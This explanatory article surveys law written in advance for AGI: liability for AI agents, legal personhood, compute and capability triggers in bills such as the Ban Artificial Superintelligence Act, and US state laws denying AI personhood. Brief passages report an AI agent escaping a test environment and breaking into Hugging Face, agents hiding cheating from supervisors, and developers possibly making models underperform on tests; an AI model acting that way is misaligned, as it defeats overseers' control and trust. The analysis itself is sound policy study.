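# Law written in advance for artificial general intelligence: rights, duties, liability and restricted areas of development

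## What it means to legislate for AGI before it exists

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. Statutes and authors set the threshold differently, and people disagree about whether any present system has reached it. Legislators and legal scholars have begun to write rules for AGI anyway. Some of these rules cover its legal status, including whether it could own property or sign a contract in its own name, and who pays for the harm it does. Others limit what developers may build, how much computing power they may use, or where they may work.

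Writers often call such rules pre-emptive, which here means "made in advance". In American law, pre-emption also refers to federal law overriding state law, which is a separate subject.

Some of what these rules would govern already happens. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, buying or signing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that by 2026 OpenAI had built a checkout into a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and Amazon had released an agent that orders from other merchants for its customers. Many of these services still ask the customer to confirm a purchase. But Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which one of the company's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the AI platform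 Hugging Face without any human telling it to.

### A flour contract

Suppose a bakery chain uses an AI agent to buy its flour. The agent signs a contract with a mill for twenty tonnes a month, and nobody at the bakery reads the terms. In the third month, the agent finds a cheaper seller and stops paying the mill. It sends the new flour to a shared warehouse and enters the wrong weight on the booking form. A rack collapses and crushes the stock of a furniture maker, who has no contract with anyone else involved.

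The mill has a right to its money, meaning a claim that a court will enforce. Someone else therefore has a duty to pay the mill. A person who fails in a duty is liable, which usually means being ordered to pay damages. The furniture maker may also have a right, because tort law (which covers civil wrongs outside contract) requires people to take reasonable care not to damage each other's property. In some fields, such as defective products, the law imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even without proof of carelessness.

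Three parties could end up with the bill. The bakery is the user. The deployer is the software firm that built the purchasing agent and offers it to customers, and the developer is the company that trained the model underneath. (Some lawyers would call the bakery a deployer as well, since it put the agent to work.)

The mill's claim is the easy one, because it can sue the bakery. American law has had a rule for this since 1999, when the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws produced the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. Every state except New York has adopted this model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two machines can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A contract normally needs human intention, and the Act's comment finds it in the decision to program and use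 the machine. The comment treats the software as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. The law firm Gamma Law, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, expects courts to be reluctant to cancel a deal merely because no human checked each step.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade law commission, reached much the same result in a model law that states may adopt. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under an optional limit in the model law, the mill could not rely on an order from the agent for twenty thousand tonnes if the bakery could not reasonably have expected it and the mill knew, or should have known, that the bakery did not expect it.

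Less extreme mistakes are harder to resolve. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises the case of an agent that fills a gap in its instructions and commits the user to far more than the user meant. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the American act as letting individuals escape such purchases if they had no chance to prevent or correct the error. But the drafters' comment limits that escape to slips by a human dealing with the other side's machine, and leaves a machine's own errors mostly to the general law of mistake. A shopper whose agent buys the wrong thing may therefore have less protection than the Forum suggests.

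The word "agent" causes some confusion here because in law it means someone with authority to bind another, as a broker binds a client. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, report an argument that software needs legal personality because its acts can bind the humans behind it only if it is a legal agent. Under the tool rule, a contract can be binding without the software having legal personality.

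The furniture maker's claim is more difficult, because no contract settles who owes it anything. For England, the fullest recent treatment is a legal statement of July 2026 from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers with backing from the Ministry of Justice. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, set out how existing law applies; they were not proposing new law, and few AI cases have reached the courts to test their reading. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises the result (he sat in the expert group that supported the drafting):

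- A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The bakery would be exposed if it let the agent book storage and never checked what it entered.
- The maker of a narrowly targeted application is also likely to be liable. A firm that sells an agent for buying flour ought to test whether it gets weights right.
- The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others failed to test enough.

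Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* highlights a second point in the statement, that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. The two points can coexist for today's products, but they conflict for AGI, which would be both the most general and the most autonomous product on the market. Its developer could cite the first point against a victim who cited the second.

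It is also possible that nobody is liable. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, imagines a cleaning robot that passes an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant for reasons no one can discover. A court could well find that some harm of this kind was foreseeable, but a negligence claim would still fail if the makers had taken every reasonable precaution, because they would not have breached a duty of care. The Commission calls this a liability gap. It sensibly adds that a gap is not always a fault in the law, because plenty of the harm that humans do to each other also goes uncompensated.

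The agent cannot be sued because it has no legal personality. For the same reason, it owes no duties and cannot break a contract or be negligent, whatever it did to the mill and the furniture. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, but a person must have committed the wrong. Whittaker notes that the bakery could be liable in this way for a careless purchasing manager who used the agent, but not for the agent itself. Even if a court did give judgment against the agent, there would be nothing to collect, since only persons can own property.

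### Legal persons and moral status

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own. Humans are natural persons, and all others are juristic persons. Companies are the familiar example, but the Law Commission also mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand. A river is a legal person only because a legislature decided to make it one, and the same would be true of an AI. Some US states have already passed laws denying AI personhood, while a proposal in Delaware would create a form of company for an AI agent to run.

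The Commission describes personhood as a bundle, commonly made up of owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued, and different kinds of person get different bundles. A company can own a factory, for example, but generally cannot vote. Letting a company own property helps the people behind it, because investors can pool their money under one name, the pool outlasts any of them, and creditors know which assets they can claim. Voting is meant to give each citizen an equal say over the rules they live under, and shareholders who are citizens already have a vote. If companies could vote, anyone with a modest sum could register a thousand of them and gain a thousand votes. Software is even easier to multiply, so an argument for letting an AI system own property does not justify letting it vote.

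Scholars who want to give AGI legal standing mostly favor commercial rights. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, propose private-law rights, meaning the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring basic claims for injury. They note that companies and states already hold such rights, and they consider political rights probably unnecessary for their purpose.

That purpose is human safety, which shows how legal personhood differs from moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, whatever the law says. A company has legal personhood but no moral status. Winding one up may hurt its staff, but it does not hurt the company. A dog has moral status without legal personhood. Most people think its pain matters in itself, and many countries punish cruelty to it, yet it cannot own property or sue its owner. Slave law likewise denied people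 the standing of persons, although their moral status was as full as anyone's.

A legislature could let an AGI sign contracts without deciding whether it feels anything. Salib and Goldstein define AGI by what it can do and set consciousness aside. They contrast their proposal with what they call wellbeing rights, such as a right not to be turned off, which resemble the proposals of scholars who fear that AI may come to suffer. The case for their own proposal depends on predictions about incentives and trade, while the case for wellbeing rights depends on whether the AI is a being that can be harmed. In practice people conflate the two. The Law Commission lists autonomy, awareness and intentionality among the thresholds that theorists have suggested for AI personhood, but awareness looks much more like a test of moral status than a test of whether a system can manage a bank account.

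### When to write the rules

Every law about a new technology faces a timing problem, usually called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Shen (2026) applies it to AI. At first, nobody can foresee how the technology will affect society, and by the time they can, it is so widely embedded that its harms are hard to regulate. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma?* adds that the little information available early on may be known only to people close to the development work. Legislators who act early on AGI may then have to get their facts from the companies they mean to regulate.

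Some early laws remain useful. The American drafters of 1999 wrote for machines that stayed within preset programming, but they thought it conceivable that agents would one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Lawyers now apply their text to shopping agents built on language models. The act has probably lasted because it defines the machines by what they do (act without human review) and because its scope is narrow. It settles only whether a contract is valid, so it doesn't help the furniture maker.

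Other early attempts led nowhere. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked whether robots, being autonomous, might need a legal status of their own. Experts replied in an open letter that personhood for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate, and the Law Commission reports that no further steps followed. Robots may also have been the wrong thing to legislate for. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which Claudio Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them, each with hardly any money. On Zucca's analysis, a law requiring every robot to hold a minimum fund, which would have looked prudent in 2017, loses its force once the "robots" are software.

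Waiting also carries a risk, because existing rules become harder to change. Firms buy insurance, sign contracts and design products around whatever rule is in force, and those who gain from it will defend it. Legal status may be especially hard to take back. Once AI systems owned assets and owed debts, withdrawing their personhood would disrupt the affairs of everyone who had traded with them. The Law Commission doubts that present systems warrant personhood, but it thinks the pace of development is reason enough to consider whether the discussion should start now.

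### Restricted areas

Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and it works badly if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. It also doesn't protect a machine that might be a victim. For both reasons, some proposals go beyond rights and damages to include restricted areas, which are parts of AI development that the law bans, licenses or confines.

- By subject, the law names a line of research and licenses or prohibits it, as a draft treaty would do for work towards superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).
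- By scale, the law applies above a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model.
- By place, the law allows the work only in certain zones or facilities, or keeps it out of them.

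## How a statute identifies the systems it covers

Any rule that assigns liability, grants a right or bans a line of research needs a trigger, a test that decides which systems it applies to. Drafters have four main options. They can compare a system with human beings, count the computation used to train it, require several traits to occur together, or cover almost everything called AI without having to define AGI.

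How precisely a statute must define the systems it covers depends on what it does to them. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends definitions "as crisp as possible" for anything the law prohibits but accepts gray areas for systems that the law only manages. This seems right, because a developer who misreads a ban may commit a crime, which is worse than wasting some time on an unnecessary report.

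### Comparison with human ability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Act, which has not passed, would outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced development. The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar released before the bill's text, covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It separately covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

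By most definitions, a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is an AGI, so the word "match" meant that a ban presented as stopping superintelligence would have stopped AGI too. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposed the proposal on the day it was announced (Marcus, 2026). He could accept a temporary pause and wants a federal AI agency, but he thought a permanent and unilateral ban went too far. His objection is stronger if the ban starts at human level.

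The sponsors seem to have noticed this. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text introduced three weeks later requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". On paper, an AI exactly as able as a person now falls outside this part of the definition.

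The change may matter less than it appears to, because AI abilities are uneven. A system that equals people on average will be far ahead of them in some fields and behind in others. Whether it is ahead in "most" fields depends on how they are divided. Chess, algebra and programming could count as three fields or one. The summary also doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. A system that outperforms the average adult at tax law may still be worse than a tax lawyer.

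According to the summary, a new cabinet-level agency would do the measuring, with advice from a board of experts. It could run a full comparison only on a finished system, which the law forbids anyone to develop. Nobody could test directly whether a system can disempower humanity, so evaluators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or evading a shutdown command.

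### Precursor traits

The bill addresses this timing problem with a list of warning signs. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six, any one of which would bring a system under the ban. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

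Reason argues that this list makes today's AI illegal. As evidence, it cites the sponsors' press release, in which they stated that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

Other evidence supports this conclusion. By August 2026, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic was reporting that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained rate from before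 AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. A court could easily find that a doubling the company calls "dramatic" is also "great".

The company's lawyers could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, not a quarter. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, supports a distinction between full and partial automation. It describes recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed, and notes that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A ban on recursive self-improvement in that sense would not cover present systems. The bill uses the term once and never defines it, according to Reason.

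That argument wouldn't help with the other traits. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, during the Hugging Face break-in, tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked. A system that did this seems to have the capacity to deceive humans. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true, but Reason's criticism of the wording looks sound for the most capable ones. If a court read the list literally, it would also cover some much simpler programs, such as a poker program that bluffs.

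### Scoring AGI by its parts

A drafter who wants to keep the human comparison could try to make it measurable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and about thirty co-authors, including Marcus, attempted this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which at least specifies the kind of human to compare it with.

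"A Definition of AGI" uses a standard psychological model of human intelligence, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, to divide general ability into ten parts, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. It scores systems on tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

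The profile is more useful than the total. A system could reach 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one week to the next, which would make it a poor substitute for an employee. A statute that used the score would therefore need to specify whether it required a minimum total or a minimum in every part. The equal weights are also a choice rather than a finding, and they don't reflect how dangerous each ability is. A model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers might gain only a few points for it.

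A worse problem is that a test with legal consequences can give developers a reason to want a low score. A developer whose product becomes illegal at 95% would much prefer 94%. It could train the model to do badly on the published tests, or delay adding the memory that the model lacks. A regulator would need secret tests and some way to detect deliberate underperformance.

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that. The Act does not ban models above this threshold but imposes extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents.

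Other drafters also use compute, but with different thresholds. The Ban Act's pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, sets its threshold for "advanced" systems ten times higher, at 10^26, as Congress Docket reports. A draft treaty against superintelligence also relies on compute limits.

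The developer calculates the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the time they run. For example, twenty thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of that speed for thirty days, perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. Regulators can check the figure against records of chips and electricity.

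The main advantage of compute as a trigger is that a developer knows before training a system how much compute it will use, so the law can apply before the system exists. The EU Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures risk only indirectly. Aguirre, who favors compute limits, calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Every year, better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, so increasingly capable systems fall below a fixed threshold. At the same time, faster hardware lets smaller groups of machines reach the threshold, so a rule aimed at a few giant companies comes to cover many others.

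Many recent models give better answers when they work on a question for longer, but the extra computation is not included in the training total. Aguirre would therefore count the computation used in both training and running a model. He would require reports on any model that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total or runs faster than 10^18 FLOP per second.

### Three traits together

Aguirre doesn't think compute can identify AGI by itself. Unless the limit is very low, he argues, a system powerful enough to disrupt society could still come in under it. He proposes a second test for AGI, which asks whether a system combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. His examples of systems that lack one of these are:

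- a capable but limited personal assistant, which is general and autonomous but weak;
- a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow;
- a highly capable general model that is passive, meaning that it can do little on its own.

The reasoning is that each missing trait leaves people some control. For example, someone has to act on a passive model's advice, and a self-driving car can't be used to plan a fraud. A system with all three traits would come under strict liability. Developers of other systems could claim a safe harbor, which would return them to ordinary fault-based liability, if they made a documented case that the system is weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe enough. This usefully puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model, instead of requiring the agency to prove that the model is an AGI.

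The Senate's Risk Evaluation Act also has a combined definition. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes superintelligence in that bill as AI that can work unsupervised for long stretches in settings without fixed limits, can "match or exceed" people in most fields, and may be able to rewrite itself to escape human control. The word "match" is less of a problem here because much of the definition's purpose is to set what a government testing program studies. If the definition is too broad, the government studies a few systems it didn't need to. According to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki, the program's aim is to provide Congress with data for later oversight.

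Aguirre's test has no numbers, so lawyers would argue over how much autonomy counts as high. Autonomy can also change after a model goes on sale. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent when a customer connects it to email and bank accounts and runs it in a loop, so that each answer leads to the next action. Its developer may have honestly claimed the safe harbor for a passive model. A statute based on this test would have to specify whether to judge a model as its developer sold it or as its customers use it, and whether a customer who makes it autonomous takes over the liability.

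### Definitions that cover nearly all AI

Ohio House Bill 469, which would deny AI systems legal personhood, defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning and problem solving. The definition applies whatever method the system uses, and "regardless of non-legally defined classifications" such as AGI or superintelligence.

Applying this definition requires no measurement. It covers a chatbot and an AGI, and probably a spam filter that learns from the messages its user deletes. This breadth does very little harm in a law that denies personhood, because no one was proposing personhood for spam filters. But the same bill also requires owners to supervise AI that could affect people's welfare or property, so it matters a good deal whether a navigation app counts as AI.

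The definition has no upper limit either, so no ability would take a future system outside the bill. The bill's sponsor wants that result, but it also means that the law provides no way to distinguish a much more sophisticated system from today's software.

### Two models under each trigger

A frontier model of late 2026, of the kind that Anthropic or OpenAI uses in its own research, works as an agent for hours at a time, and its training presumably took well over 10^25 FLOP. A protein-design model takes a scientist's description of a protein and proposes a sequence of amino acids that might produce it. ESM3, one such model, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, according to its developer, EvolutionaryScale.

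| Trigger | Frontier model | Protein-design model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human comparison, Ban Act summary ("match or exceed") | Probably covered | Not covered; it does one kind of task |
| Human comparison, Ban Act as introduced ("exceed" in most domains) | Disputable; depends on how one counts domains | Not covered |
| Precursor traits, Ban Act | Covered, on several traits | Possibly covered, if it could help design a biological weapon |
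| Training compute, EU AI Act | Covered | Not covered; below 10^25 and not general-purpose |
| Aguirre's three traits | Covered, unless the developer makes a safety case | Not covered; narrow and passive |
| Ohio House Bill 469 | Covered | Probably covered; it learns and solves problems |

The frontier model clearly meets nearly every trigger, including those that may have been meant for more advanced systems. The protein model is nothing like an AGI, so a law about legal status or general autonomy can safely leave it out. A law about catastrophic harm needs to account for it, because a tool that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin. Among these triggers, only the Ban Act's list of precursor traits covers that danger, and the list means the Act is no longer specifically about superintelligence.

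A compute threshold can cover specialized biological models if the drafter sets a separate one for them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The protein model ESM3 would have exceeded the lower threshold.

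### Doubtful cases and later changes

The EU leaves doubtful cases to a regulator, the European Commission. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP may argue that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The threshold is therefore a starting point, and the Commission can correct mistakes in either direction.

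Roll Call reports that under the Ban Act, companies would submit plans to the new department before development and would need its approval before public deployment. The department would therefore see many borderline systems early, but criminal courts would ultimately decide what the bill means because it carries prison terms. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and a phrase such as "greatly accelerate" could be challenged on that ground. Reason points out that the penalties extend to reckless violations, so a developer who suspected that the bill covered a model and continued anyway could be guilty without intending to break the law.

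Definitions also need revising as the technology changes. The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold by a delegated act, a type of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects. The Senate's Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Secretary write a replacement for its 10^26 threshold, but Congress would have to approve it. So if legislators do nothing, a change proposed by officials takes effect in the EU but not in the United States. The European default is better for a measure that goes out of date as quickly as training compute, although it gives officials a lot of power.

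The EU Act also has a standard that can change without amendment. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model could in principle fall below it because other models improved, without becoming less dangerous.

The Ban Act would forbid possessing a covered system as well as building one. If the department or Congress later broadened the definition, a model that a company had trained lawfully and now only stores could become illegal to keep. Drafters would need to give such companies time to delete the model, hand it over or apply for permission.

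## Laws that deny AI legal personhood in advance

In 2017, the European Parliament considered granting robots a legal status. It asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people for damage done by robots. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

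An open letter against this idea had more than 150 signatories by April 2018. They argued that basing the new status on that of natural persons would give robots human rights, while basing it on that of companies would require people behind each robot to represent and direct it, and an autonomous robot was supposed to have none. They also thought that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do.

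In October 2020, Parliament changed its position and adopted a resolution stating that AI systems have no legal personality and proposing strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. Neither resolution was binding, so EU law neither grants AI personhood nor rules it out.

### Two bans and two definitions

An exclusion law is a statute that denies AI legal personhood, declares it not conscious, or both. Legislators in twelve American states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). By September 2026, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted one.

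The first of these laws, Idaho's, had little to do with AI. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), Representative Tammy Nichols told a Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared personhood for animals. Her first draft denied personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". Read literally, this covered human beings, who are animals, and arguably companies. A second draft specified nonhuman animals and preserved the status of any corporation or other entity that Idaho recognized before July 1, 2022. Nichols conceded that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for nonhumans and called the bill "proactive". It passed easily, and the governor signed it in March 2022.

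The Idaho law doesn't define personhood or specify who may not grant it. Its exception also has a cut-off date, so it may not protect a kind of company that Idaho first recognizes after July 2022. A new business form built around an AI system could therefore be open to challenge.

The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is more exact. It bars any "governmental entity" from granting or recognizing legal personhood in eleven categories, which include AI, land, weather and astronomical objects. "Governmental entity" covers courts, local councils, agencies that make rules, and the Legislature itself. Legal personhood means the rights and obligations of an individual, or those of a person other than an individual, "under the laws of this state". The second half of that definition matters most for AI, because it rules out the rights of a company as well as those of a human.

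It is unclear whether Utah's law lets the state give an AI system some of the rights of a legal person or none of them. If some are allowed, the state could let an AI system hold a bank account without making it a person. Senator Michael Kennedy, who supported the bill, applied that reading to the Great Salt Lake, arguing that the Legislature could give the lake a right to "be functional" without calling it a person. Opponents who later sued the state read the law as forbidding even one such right.

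The remaining two laws are definitions. North Dakota's bill began as a ban so broad that it covered corporations and government bodies. Liebman notes that legislators then removed the ban and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. He therefore does not count the law as a ban, although Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) describes it as one.

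Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the Tennessee Code. The bill's sponsors originally wanted to define "life" and "natural person" too, but the Senate dropped both definitions on April 6, 2026, leaving only one sentence, according to the bill tracker LegiList. The bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy, another tracker, and became law later that month.

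A definition settles how courts read a word in existing statutes. It doesn't stop the legislature from using the word differently in a new statute, and it probably doesn't change judge-made law. By Liebman's test, Tennessee's measure would not count as a ban either, which leaves two bans and two definitions.

### Bills that have not passed

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, executive director of The Harder Problem, counted at least nine states with such laws or bills. He wrote before Tennessee's bill became law and before the count of twelve in AI Frontiers. The following bills were not law at last report.

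| State | What the bill would do | Last known position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oklahoma | Deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; not law by September |
| Ohio | Deny personhood, declare AI nonsentient and assign liability | Third committee hearing in November 2025; no recorded vote |
| Missouri | One bill copies Utah's list; another also declares AI nonsentient | Not law by September 2026 |
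| South Carolina and Washington | Copy Utah's list | Not law by September 2026 |
| Kentucky | Confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

The legislatures of Oklahoma, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington finish their regular sessions by early summer, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in 2027. Ohio's *House Bill 469* has no listed hearing after November 13, 2025, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the two-year session ends in December 2026.

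These laws have spread partly through copying. Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721* reproduces Utah's categories, including atmospheric gases. In Washington, Rost reports, Representative Hunter Abell introduced his version after Everett voters gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and the bill covered AI because AI was already on the copied list. The newer bills are more often about AI itself. Most sponsors have been Republicans, but James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, identifies Kentucky's sponsor as Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat.

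### Ohio House Bill 469

Ohio's bill is the most ambitious of those with a published text. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* in September 2025. It would declare all AI systems "nonsentient entities" under state law, and it contains these prohibitions:

- No AI system may have any form of legal personhood, or "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".
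- No AI system may marry or enter a similar union, with a human or with another AI system.
- No AI system may serve as an officer, director or manager of a company or other legal entity.
- The law would not recognize an AI system as able to own, control or hold title to property, including land, patents, financial accounts and digital assets.

The bill doesn't punish anyone for trying. A marriage or an appointment would simply be void.

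The bill assigns anything of value that an AI system produces to the person responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation", who may be three different people. If the bakery's purchasing agent in the flour example bought too much and resold the surplus at a profit, the developer, the software firm and the bakery could each claim the money under this clause. The bill does not settle which of them would get it, though their contracts probably would.

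The rules on harm have a similar problem. The owner or user who directed or employed an AI system is responsible for any harm from it, "direct or indirect", even if someone misused the system. Read literally, this is strict liability, and the bakery would have to pay the furniture maker whose stock was crushed. But the next section provides that an owner who fails to supervise a system "may" be negligent, and that provision would be unnecessary if owners were already strictly liable.

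Under the bill, developers and manufacturers would be liable only if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm. Misuse by a customer would not make them liable unless a victim proved negligence or a design defect. However, the bill defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise has authority over a system. A victim could argue that a company protected as a developer is still liable as an owner.

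The bill would also rule out particular excuses. A company could not reduce its liability merely by labeling its product "aligned" or "ethically trained". A victim could pursue a parent company that deliberately left its AI subsidiary with too little money to pay damages, or that used layers of companies to deflect blame. Owners or developers would have to report incidents that cause death, serious injury or major property damage. The bill also defines "emergent properties" as behavior that nobody specifically programmed, but *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) points out that the term appears nowhere else in the bill.

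Witnesses disagreed about whether Ohio needs the bill. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, argued that product liability law already covers negligent or defective design (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). Cory Scott, of Cleveland State University's cybersecurity center, replied that product liability law generally doesn't cover software, because software isn't tangible property. If Scott is right, Ohio law has a gap that the bill might not close, because the bill's clause on developers has to be "consistent with principles of product liability", and a court could take those principles to exclude software.

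Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, have a different worry about the bill's broad definition of AI, which Claggett has promised to narrow. They ask whether a patient with an AI-driven brain implant could still marry. The patient almost certainly could, since a court would treat the patient as a natural person with a medical device. Their objection to the clause on consciousness is much stronger.

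### Personhood, consciousness and blame

The Ohio bill denies AI legal personhood, makes a claim about AI's inner nature, and is meant to stop firms from blaming their software. These are easy to confuse, but a legislature could do any one of them without the others.

Most sponsors of the recent bills mainly want to keep humans accountable. Claggett wants courts to hold the human wrongdoer responsible, not "some machine that somebody hid behind". Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told SAN that he wanted to keep companies from shifting blame for accidents onto AI (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Camuel's proposal in Kentucky has the same aim for crimes (Buczek 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

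*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) opposes personhood for AI because it could work like incorporation, which usually protects the people behind a company from its debts. A victim might have to sue the AI system itself, which its makers may have given hardly any money. Courts can make a company's owners pay, but Kalantry notes that they rarely do. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) goes further and argues that personhood for frontier AI would be "disastrous".

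These are good reasons not to grant AI personhood carelessly, but they are weaker support for a ban, because AI systems are not legal persons now. A firm's best defense today is usually that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what happened, and that defense works just as well if the AI has no legal status. An exclusion law that only denied personhood would not help the infant in the Law Commission's example, who was injured by a cleaning robot that had passed every test. Idaho's and Utah's exclusion laws contain no liability rule, and neither does Tennessee's single sentence. California, by contrast, has barred defendants from pleading that an AI acted autonomously, without deciding whether an AI can be a legal person.

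The claim that existing law already reaches the firms holds for most cases where a company sold a bad product or failed to supervise one, but it is overstated for highly autonomous agents. AI Frontiers, which opposes the exclusion bills, accepts that it could be difficult to prove any particular human or company at fault for what such an agent does. A legislature worried about these agents needs a rule on who pays, such as strict liability, which Ohio's bill may or may not create.

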